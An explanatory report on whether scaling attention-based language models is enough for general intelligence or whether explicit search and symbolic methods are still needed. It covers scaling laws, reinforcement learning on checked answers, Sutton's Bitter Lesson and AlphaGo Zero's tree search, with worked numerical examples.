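# Are scale and attention enough for general intelligence, or are search and symbolic methods still needed?

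## What attention, scale, search and symbolic methods are

Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets by working through examples. Since 2017, developers have improved transformers mostly by making them bigger, training them on more text and using more computing power. Some researchers expect this approach to lead to general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Others think such networks will always need to be combined with older techniques, either search, in which a program tries out options and compares them, or symbolic methods, in which a program applies stated rules.

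Leading AI researchers disagree about whether scaling is enough. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer (not to be confused with the network), quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as ruling out human-level AI from scaling language models alone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about half. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked its members whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority said no, and most wanted a heavy dose of symbolic AI added. The survey measured opinion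 and predates the results of 2026.

There are more than two camps. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which believers in scale often cite, Richard Sutton argues that methods that exploit ever more computation beat methods that encode human insight. But the methods he praises are "search and learning", so someone who agrees with him can want search and still reject hand-written rules. Sceptics of scale also disagree with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of why experts give such different dates for general intelligence, describes some who expect better architectures or some added symbolic reasoning to close the gap between present systems and general intelligence. It also describes a stronger doubt, that present systems may be unable even to invent the architectures needed.

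### Predicting the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Pretraining repeats this prediction across a very large body of text. At each position, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred.

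Nobody gives the model grammar rules or a list of facts. The text it learns to predict includes worked sums, legal arguments and computer programs, and reliably predicting the last line of a sum requires something close to doing the sum. To produce new text, ordinary software picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text.

### Attention

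For each position in the text, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and what the network has computed about it so far. Attention passes information between these positions. In "Anna ran because she was late", the vector at "she" becomes more useful once it includes information from the vector at "Anna".

For every position the network computes three further vectors from the current one, using weights that it has learned. The query stands for what the position needs, the key for what it has to offer, and the value for the content that it passes on. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, combines them in one formula:

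Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ compares each query with each key by a dot product, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

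For example, suppose a query (1, 0) is compared with two positions that have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 10 and 20. The dot products of the query with the keys are 1 and 0. Dividing them by √2 gives about 0.71 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives about 2.03 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. The output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 20, or about 13.3. The position whose key matches the query gets about twice the weight of the other, even though its value is smaller. In a real model the values are long vectors, but the arithmetic is the same.

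Attention divides the dot products by √d because they tend to grow with the vectors' dimension, d. Without this division, the softmax would often put almost all the weight on one position, leaving very small gradients for training.

A transformer runs many of these attention operations in parallel, follows them with a small network that processes each position separately, and repeats this in every layer. The attention formula has no step for trying an option and undoing it, and it contains no explicit rules. The number of layers is fixed, so a long calculation can need more successive steps than the layers provide. Chain of thought is a way to address this limit.

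### What developers scale

Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used for training, which is roughly proportional to the product of the first two. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and data, so developers can estimate the gain from a larger training run before paying for it.

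More recently, developers have also scaled inference compute, the computation that a finished model uses to produce an answer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from general intelligence to superintelligence, counts this as part of the same trend and leaves open whether quantitative gains add up to a change in kind. The paper notes that more computation helps little with some problems, such as those that computer scientists call NP-hard. One example is planning the shortest round trip through many cities. People usually tackle NP-hard problems with good rules of thumb and approximations.

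### Chain of thought and training by checked answers

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. Asked for 12 × 34, a model can write 48 for 12 × 4, then 360 for 12 × 30, then 408. Each written token goes back into the network as input, so the text serves as working memory, and the model runs through all its layers again for each new token. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks long multiplication into very small steps in this way, such as multiplying two single digits, adding a carry or attaching a digit to the left of a number, and trains a model on each.

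Pretraining alone does not make a model use such steps reliably, so developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The news outlet Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, while most of what the models know still comes from pretraining.

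*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows the mechanism on a simple task called parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples included a running tally along the string, and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining on millions of 50-bit strings, a transformer that always chose its most probable next token answered in one token and did no better than chance. After a short period of reinforcement learning, it reached 100 percent accuracy, and its answers grew from one token to fifty.

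The jump comes from training only on correct answers. Out of 100 sampled answers, about 25 contain the tally and are right. The other 75 are guesses, of which half are right by luck. Answers with the tally therefore make up 25 of the 62.5 correct ones, or 40 percent. The next round brings their share to 57 percent. The odds of an answer containing the tally double each round, so most answers soon contain it.

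In this experiment, reinforcement learning amplified a procedure that the model had already learned in pretraining. Tsilivis and colleagues assume this prior learning in their setup, but in one test, where only a tenth of the seven-digit multiplication examples included worked steps, the model did not learn the procedure in pretraining, and reinforcement learning could not make up for this. The experiment does not settle how far the same account fits the largest models.

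### Search and symbolic methods

A chess player mentally tries taking a pawn with the knight, notices that a bishop would recapture, and tries a rook move instead. A program using explicit search works similarly. It lists the legal moves, follows each with the opponent's possible replies, scores the positions at the end of each line, and picks the move that holds up best against good replies. This is difficult because there are so many lines. With 30 legal moves a turn, looking four moves ahead, two for each side, produces 810,000 lines. Scientific American puts the tree of possible moves in Go at about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go grandmaster, used a method called Monte Carlo tree search to examine only a small part of the tree, with neural networks picking out the promising moves.

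A symbolic method applies stated rules to discrete symbols. A program that holds the statements "countries have borders" and "Andorra is a country" can derive that Andorra has borders, even if nobody wrote that down. It will do the same without error for every other country on its list. The store of statements is called a knowledge base, and the program that draws the conclusions is called an inference engine. Cyc is the largest attempt to write a knowledge base by hand. Ordinary computer programs are also symbolic methods, including the one in a pocket calculator. These methods lack any knowledge that people cannot put into words. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors could not explain.

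Search and symbolic methods are often used together, since a chess program needs exact rules to determine which moves are legal, but they don't have to be. A program can derive Andorra's borders without trying out alternatives, and the scores in a search can come from a neural network, as they do in Stockfish, the strongest chess program. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, instead makes the main distinction between search and approximation, which is what neural networks do, and expects general intelligence to come from a fusion of tools.

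### What general intelligence means

In this report, general intelligence means the ability to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as people do them. There is no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The researcher François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system learns skills it was not designed or trained for. The paper also includes press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define it as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

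The choice of definition matters for the dispute about scale because vast stored knowledge helps a great deal with paid work and much less with Chollet's criterion. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the well-educated adult as its standard and scores models on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems of 2024 and 2025 did not meet this standard, because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities and theirs were uneven. They were strong on knowledge but poor at storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

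### Three readings of "scale suffices"

Even with the goal fixed, the claim that scale is enough can mean three things. The narrow reading is that a large enough pretrained network is sufficient, even if it answers immediately. The middle reading allows further training so that the network can reason at length before it answers. The wide reading also lets it use outside programs, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter or a proof checker. People on both sides switch between these readings. A critic might cite a wrong answer that a model gave without any working to rebut someone who never claimed it could succeed that way. Enthusiasts make a similar mistake when they cite a result that a model reached with tools as proof of what the network can do by itself.

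Multiplying long numbers separates the readings well because a digit of the product can depend on many pairs of input digits. In a product of two four-digit numbers, for example, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten digit products and their carries. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. On the minimal reasoning setting, it used about 21 tokens per problem and got 14.2 percent exactly right. On the maximal setting, it used about 8,749 tokens per problem and got 97.8 percent right. The researchers told the model not to use tools but could not check whether it used them, so they treat the scores as upper bounds. The 14.2 percent score also only approximates a test of the narrow reading, since GPT-5 had already been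 through reasoning training.

A transformer can multiply without writing out intermediate steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on four-digit multiplication problems and their answers alone. It got under 1 percent right, and a larger one did no better. They then trained another small transformer with the intermediate steps written out, and gradually removed those steps until only the question and answer remained. It got 100 percent right. So parameters that solve these problems exist, but ordinary training on answers does not find them. Kreitner and colleagues got a similar result by changing the input. When each number was a single token in binary form, a network of only 117 million parameters got 97.8 percent of products exactly right, with no written steps.

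On the middle reading, progress has been quick. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, reported in 2024 that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication and that o1, an early reasoning model, struggled beyond nine digits. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with reasoning set to high. Each model got all 120 products right, with numbers of up to 20 digits. The models made mistakes only on 300-digit and 1,000-digit additions. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums were complete answers in the same form as its correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

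A calculator removes nearly all of the difficulty. The model writes the multiplication as a line of code, an interpreter computes the product, and the model copies it into the reply. GPT-5 on its minimal setting could use this method to solve the same problems it mostly fails without it. It would still have to recognise that a calculation is needed and write it correctly, which Kreitner and colleagues count as a remaining source of error. But the network would mainly be copying, as Tsilivis and colleagues remark, while a program that applies the rules of arithmetic to symbols would produce the digits.

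## The case that scale is enough

Many people who expect scale to be enough cite the history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, which helps at first. After some years the gains run out, and a rival program overtakes theirs with a simpler method and far more computation.

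Sutton explains this by the falling price of computation. A research project lasts a few years, so researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. Adding human knowledge is then almost the only way to improve a program. Soon after the project ends, much more computing power is available, but a program built around expert knowledge is often too complicated to take advantage of it.

Deep Blue, an IBM computer that relied on massive search, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, when most computer chess researchers were trying to capture human understanding of the game. A similar shift happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton says this work proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched on a large scale and learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s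 speech recognition competition, statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Neural networks trained on huge amounts of data later did better still. In vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks learn what to look for, and their designers build in little beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture.

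The essay is an argument only against hand-written knowledge. The chess and Go programs succeeded through search, so someone who wants to add Monte Carlo tree search to a language model can cite the essay too.

The history is also more mixed than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, in undated notes on the essay, points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but scored them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature, which gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman play without such features, as Sutton would expect. But Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten AlphaZero's approach on 1997 hardware. Sutton claims only that general methods win "ultimately", which gives little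 guidance about the next five or ten years.

Nielsen also notes that programmers still write operating systems and pocket calculators with symbolic techniques. He quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who suggests that the lesson applies mostly where knowledge of a problem is weak or hard to express mathematically, which is true of language but not of arithmetic.

### What a scaling law predicts

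Sutton's essay gives no figure for how much a given increase in computation buys. For language models, scaling laws do. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error per token, measured by the negative logarithm described earlier. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

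The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The same team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and dividing 406.4 by that gives a parameter term of 0.083. For the data term, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and dividing 410.7 by that gives 0.163. Adding both terms to 1.69 gives an error of about 1.94. The table compares this with DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and with an imaginary model that has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

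| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took roughly the same amount of computation to train. Gopher was four times larger but was trained on too little text for its size, and Chinchilla beat it on most tests, as the formula implied. The formula had been fitted only to smaller models, with up to about 16 billion parameters, so this result tested it beyond the range of the original data.

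The imaginary model needs about a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla and halves the part of the error that scale can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 percent, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5 percent. These gains are small but predictable, which is why companies have been willing to pay for them.

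Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues revised the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). They reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. The original team had also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed over 600,000 training runs, when they probably did fewer than 500. The new fit puts E at about 1.82. By this estimate, Chinchilla was only 0.16 above the floor, so there was less left to gain than the original fit implied. Error still falls smoothly towards a floor as models and datasets grow.

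### From lower error to general ability

The case for scale depends on a link between lower prediction error and intelligence, since the two are not the same. Its supporters have made bolder claims about that link over time.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that error fell smoothly as model size, data and computation grew, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as a network's depth and width mattered little. They suggested that this smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth hides the particular inventions behind it. They also advised developers to put most extra computation into larger models, but Hoffmann's team overturned that advice. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song trace much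 of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and to the small size of its models.

Later in 2020 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. GPT-3 had just shown that a language model could pick up tasks it had not been trained on after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In Branwen's strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Nielsen quotes Branwen describing OpenAI as having staked its future on this idea while most rivals doubted it.

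Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), that he still believes it. The hypothesis is that clever new methods matter very little compared with the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. The last two of his seven factors concern numerical stability, which keeps very large training runs from breaking down.

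Amodei counts both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as suitable objectives, so his hypothesis includes the middle reading of "scale suffices", in which developers train the network further to reason at length. He says that performance on a wide variety of tasks now rises with the logarithm of the time spent on reinforcement learning, much as prediction improved with pretraining. He sees a 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, up from about even odds when he first saw scaling work in 2019. His remaining doubt about the method is about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

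Amodei has been just as confident in his essays. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI would be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if exponential progress continued, though he added that this was not certain. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly program four years earlier and now produced most of the code at the big AI developers.

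Amodei's account of the most recent progress fits the original hypothesis less neatly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. If much of that help consists of better algorithms, then new methods matter more than he allowed in 2017. Computation has also grown less than one might guess. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports Anthropic as saying that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. That is about 170 times what Chinchilla used. Chinchilla had no reinforcement learning, so the other items on Amodei's list must explain some of the difference in ability.

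### Why predicting text might require reasoning

Why should a network that learns to guess the next word also learn to reason? The usual answer is sometimes called the subsumption argument, because it treats search and rule-following as things that prediction will come to include. It goes like this:

1. People write text, and they often search, reason or apply rules before they write. A chess player compares several moves before recording one, and a student works through a sum before writing down the total.
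2. The next token therefore often depends on the result of that work.
3. A network that can do the same work gives the right token a higher probability, which lowers its error.
4. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to lower the error, so it favours networks that can do the work.
5. With enough parameters, text and computation, the network will learn to search, reason and apply rules, and separate programs for these will be unnecessary.

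Suppose a chess book prints a position and then the move a grandmaster chose. A model that has learned only which moves look natural might give that move a probability of 10 percent, while one that can calculate the tactics might give it 50 percent. Calculation would therefore cut the error on that token from 2.30 to 0.69, so training pushes the model towards it.

Predicting a text can require abilities that its writer lacked. If a page prints a large number followed by its two prime factors, the writer may have started with the factors and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factorise it to predict what follows, which is much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, makes this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Training on human text therefore doesn't automatically limit a model to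 human ability.

The fourth and fifth steps are a problem because rewarding an ability does not guarantee that training will produce it. In the chess example, the better model's error is 1.61 lower on a single token. If one token in 10,000 is like this, the average error falls by only 0.00016, compared with an improvement of about 0.12 in the last row of the table. A model can therefore have a very low average error and still be unable to calculate a chess move. Branwen replies that the easy gains run out. A network first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, and eventually can improve only by getting facts, causes and reasoning right. That may be true in the limit, but each further halving of the removable error takes about a hundred times more computation.

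Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. In the multiplication experiment by Bai and colleagues, the small transformer did not learn to multiply when trained on answers alone, even though training rewarded correct multiplication at every digit it had to predict.

The intermediate steps were missing in that experiment, and people often leave them out of what they write. A published proof rarely includes the failed attempts, and a newspaper's chess column gives the winning move without the moves that the player rejected. Such text therefore trains a network on the results of search far more often than on the search itself. This makes the subsumption argument more convincing for models that are also trained with reinforcement learning, because they can write out their own attempts and training rewards the ones that succeed.

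Researchers have tested the argument by examining what trained networks represent internally, and two experiments described in Transformer had opposite results. In 2022 researchers trained an early GPT variant on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The network formed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later study, researchers trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York City. The predictions were nearly flawless, but the transformers' internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence about how a network makes its predictions, including whether it uses search. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look inside the network or test it on unfamiliar problems.

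### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models fit the bitter lesson in some ways and go against it in others. They use massive computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Sutton sees imitation as the main problem. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation, which he thinks is different from learning what will happen in the world. An agent that learns from experience acts, observes the result and corrects itself. It has a goal, so some actions are better than others. Sutton argues that a language model has no goal in this sense, because predicting a token does not change anything. It also does not learn from surprises once people are using it, because its parameters stay fixed.

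Patel replied that imitation could be a starting point. A model that has read human solutions will sometimes solve a new problem correctly, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. He pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a model can work out the consequences of an operation from known rules, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He accepted that people could in principle start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said this has always turned out badly because researchers become attached to the human knowledge.

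The parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues supports Patel on this point, because reinforcement learning worked by building on what imitation had taught. In their multiplication test, reinforcement learning had nothing to build on and failed, which shows why Sutton worries about depending on human examples.

Patel also argued that people learn a great deal by imitation. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. The two disagree about what intelligence is, and benchmark scores are unlikely to settle that. This report defines general intelligence in terms of the intellectual tasks that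 people do, and Patel's examples seem more relevant to that definition.

Patel put a version of the objection to Amodei, asking why a truly general learner would need so much special training to use a spreadsheet. Amodei compared reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue patterns it had never seen, for example by predicting house prices from a list of sizes and prices. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of training tasks grows. He admits that it is puzzling how much data models need, since people never see trillions of words. He suggests that pretraining partly fills the role that evolution played for the human brain, and that a model then learns quickly from its prompt.

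Sutton's more recent position is easier to reconcile with Amodei's. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and says that skilful use of language makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, has no objection to pretraining, but both object that learning stops afterwards. They argue that the world is far too complex for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, whether from the internet or from artificial training data, so the system has to keep learning while it is in use.

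Continuing to train a model on each new experience does not work well, because it can erase what the model learned earlier. Oak Lab hopes to prevent this by letting each parameter change at its own learned rate and by regularly adding new units with random weights, some of which will prove useful. Sutton wants a better learning algorithm rather than hand-written rules, and he told Patel that search and learning had "totally won" against symbolic methods. He and Amodei both have companies based on their views.

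### If a new idea is needed after all

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that general intelligence might not be far away even if language models can never reach it. People who think they never will often conclude that general intelligence must be far off.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the typical wait for an equally important idea would be nine more years. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it would be 16. In the usual form of the rule, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than t further years is T/(T + t), which is 75 percent when t is a third of T. So there is a 25 percent chance that an idea as important as the transformer will arrive within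 three years, and the same chance that one as important as deep learning will arrive within a little over five. Alexander notes that believers in language models expect general intelligence about that soon anyway.

He adds that companies already have the computers to scale up a new idea, whereas most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. If language models stop improving, he expects the companies to try the many proposals researchers have already made until one works, and then carry on scaling.

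The dates are the weakest part of Alexander's argument. They depend on which past discoveries count as landmarks and on a rule that uses no information about AI. The next discovery as important as the transformer might not supply what is missing, and general intelligence could need several such discoveries. Alexander also assumes that companies won't risk pursuing new approaches while the old one still works, but Transformer reports that they are already looking for alternatives. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

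Still, Alexander separates the question of what general intelligence requires from the question of when it will arrive, which people often merge. Someone can believe that language models need explicit search or symbolic methods and also expect general intelligence within a few years. Adding search would not require a new paradigm in his sense, since programs such as AlphaGo combined it with neural networks before the transformer existed.

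## The case for explicit search

The programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker all do much of their calculation during the game. Supporters of explicit search often start with these programs because researchers can switch the search off and measure the difference. One of the best documented is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random play and learned without human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

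### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a board position, the network returns a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the game's outcome. The search program uses these outputs to grow a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree, it stores three numbers: P, the network's probability for the move; N, how many times the search has tried the move; and Q, the average value of the positions reached through it.

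The program then repeats four steps. During training it did so 1,600 times for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

1. **Select.** Start from the current position and keep following the move with the highest score until the path reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expand.** Add the legal moves from that position to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** Run the network once on the position to get its value and the probabilities of those moves.
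4. **Back up.** Return along the path, adding one to N for each move and including the new value in each Q.

The score in the first step is:

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The total is the number of visits to all moves from the same position, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have worked well so far. The other term is higher for moves with a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as a move is visited more.

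Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 16 visits in total, so the square root is 4.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 3.6 / 11 = 0.33 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 1.8 / 6 = 0.30 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.30 | 0.50 |

The search tries B next, although the network first gave A twice the probability. If the new position has a value of 0.25, B's average falls to 0.50 and its score to 0.77, so the search goes back to A. If the value is 0.85, B's average rises to 0.60 and the search looks further into B. On the opponent's turns, the program picks the moves that are best for the opponent, so a move keeps a high average only if it still leads to good positions after strong replies. In serious games, the program plays the move with the most visits, since a high average over a few visits could be a fluke.

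"Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. Earlier Go programs judged a position by quickly playing it out to the end, partly at random. AlphaGo Zero uses its neural network's estimate of the position's value instead.

The search also produces the network's training data. Suppose that after 1,600 rounds, A has 600 visits, B has 900 and C has 100. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 37.5, 56.25 and 6.25 percent, and its value towards the actual result of the game. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the error to reduce is:

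(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result, v is the predicted value, π is the share of search visits each move received, and p is the predicted probability of each move. The second part is the same kind of error that pretraining reduces in a language model, but its target comes from a search instead of human text. As the network improves, the search becomes stronger and produces better targets for training it.

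DeepMind soon applied the method to other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used separate networks for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), trained with almost identical settings. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a leading program with hand-written scoring rules, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, with its network directing the search to promising lines. Its strength also grew faster than Stockfish's with extra thinking time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

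### What search added in board games

To measure the contribution of search, the AlphaGo Zero team entered the network in a tournament without search, so that it played whichever move it rated most probable. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with search and five seconds a move, reached 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75 percent of games, and a lead of 2,130 implies that the weaker side would win about one game in 200,000. Improvements to the network had smaller effects. A newer type of network added a little over 600 points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more.

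The bare network was still a good player, with a rating close to the 3,144 of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion. A blog post, *truth from zero* (2017), puts the full program more than 1,500 points above the best human players, so search probably raised the program from below their level to far above it. But the bare network had also learned from the results of search, so we can't infer from its rating how good a network trained without search would be.

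Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training a given amount of search can replace in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated them by having them play each other. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the size of the search tree during play, from one position to 512. With ten times as much training computation, a network needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

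Adding search can take less total compute than adding training, even though it looks less efficient, because developers train a program in advance but run a search only when they need a move. Suppose a program took a million units of compute to train and uses one unit per move. To make it stronger, its owner could use nine million more units on training or 14 more on every move. Adding search then takes less total compute for roughly the first 640,000 moves. Jones had expected search to have an even larger advantage, and suggests that the result arises because a search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for all of them.

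The experiment also shows limits to search. For any one network, the gains from a bigger tree eventually levelled off. More training could also make up for a smaller tree, even one with a single position, so on a 9×9 board enough training could replace search completely. Replacing search gets much harder on larger boards. With the tree fixed at 64 positions, the training computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that trend continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much training as on 9×9.

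*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) describes a related test in Connect Four. The researchers fixed the computation for each move, so a bigger network could search only a smaller tree. Strength increased regularly with network size up to a point, beyond which the networks fell below the trend. With a larger computation budget, that point came at a larger network size. A developer with limited time per move therefore has to balance network size against tree size, at least in small games with exact rules.

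### Search in poker

Poker got Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, interested in search. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) says that the annual contest between poker programs had become a competition to scale up models. In 2015 his team at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four top professionals, and its program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds (compulsory bets) per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. In a comment on the blog caihuaiguang, Brown partly blames the annual contest's rules. They allowed unlimited training but only two processor cores and a few seconds per hand during play, so teams spent over $10,000 on training and neglected planning.

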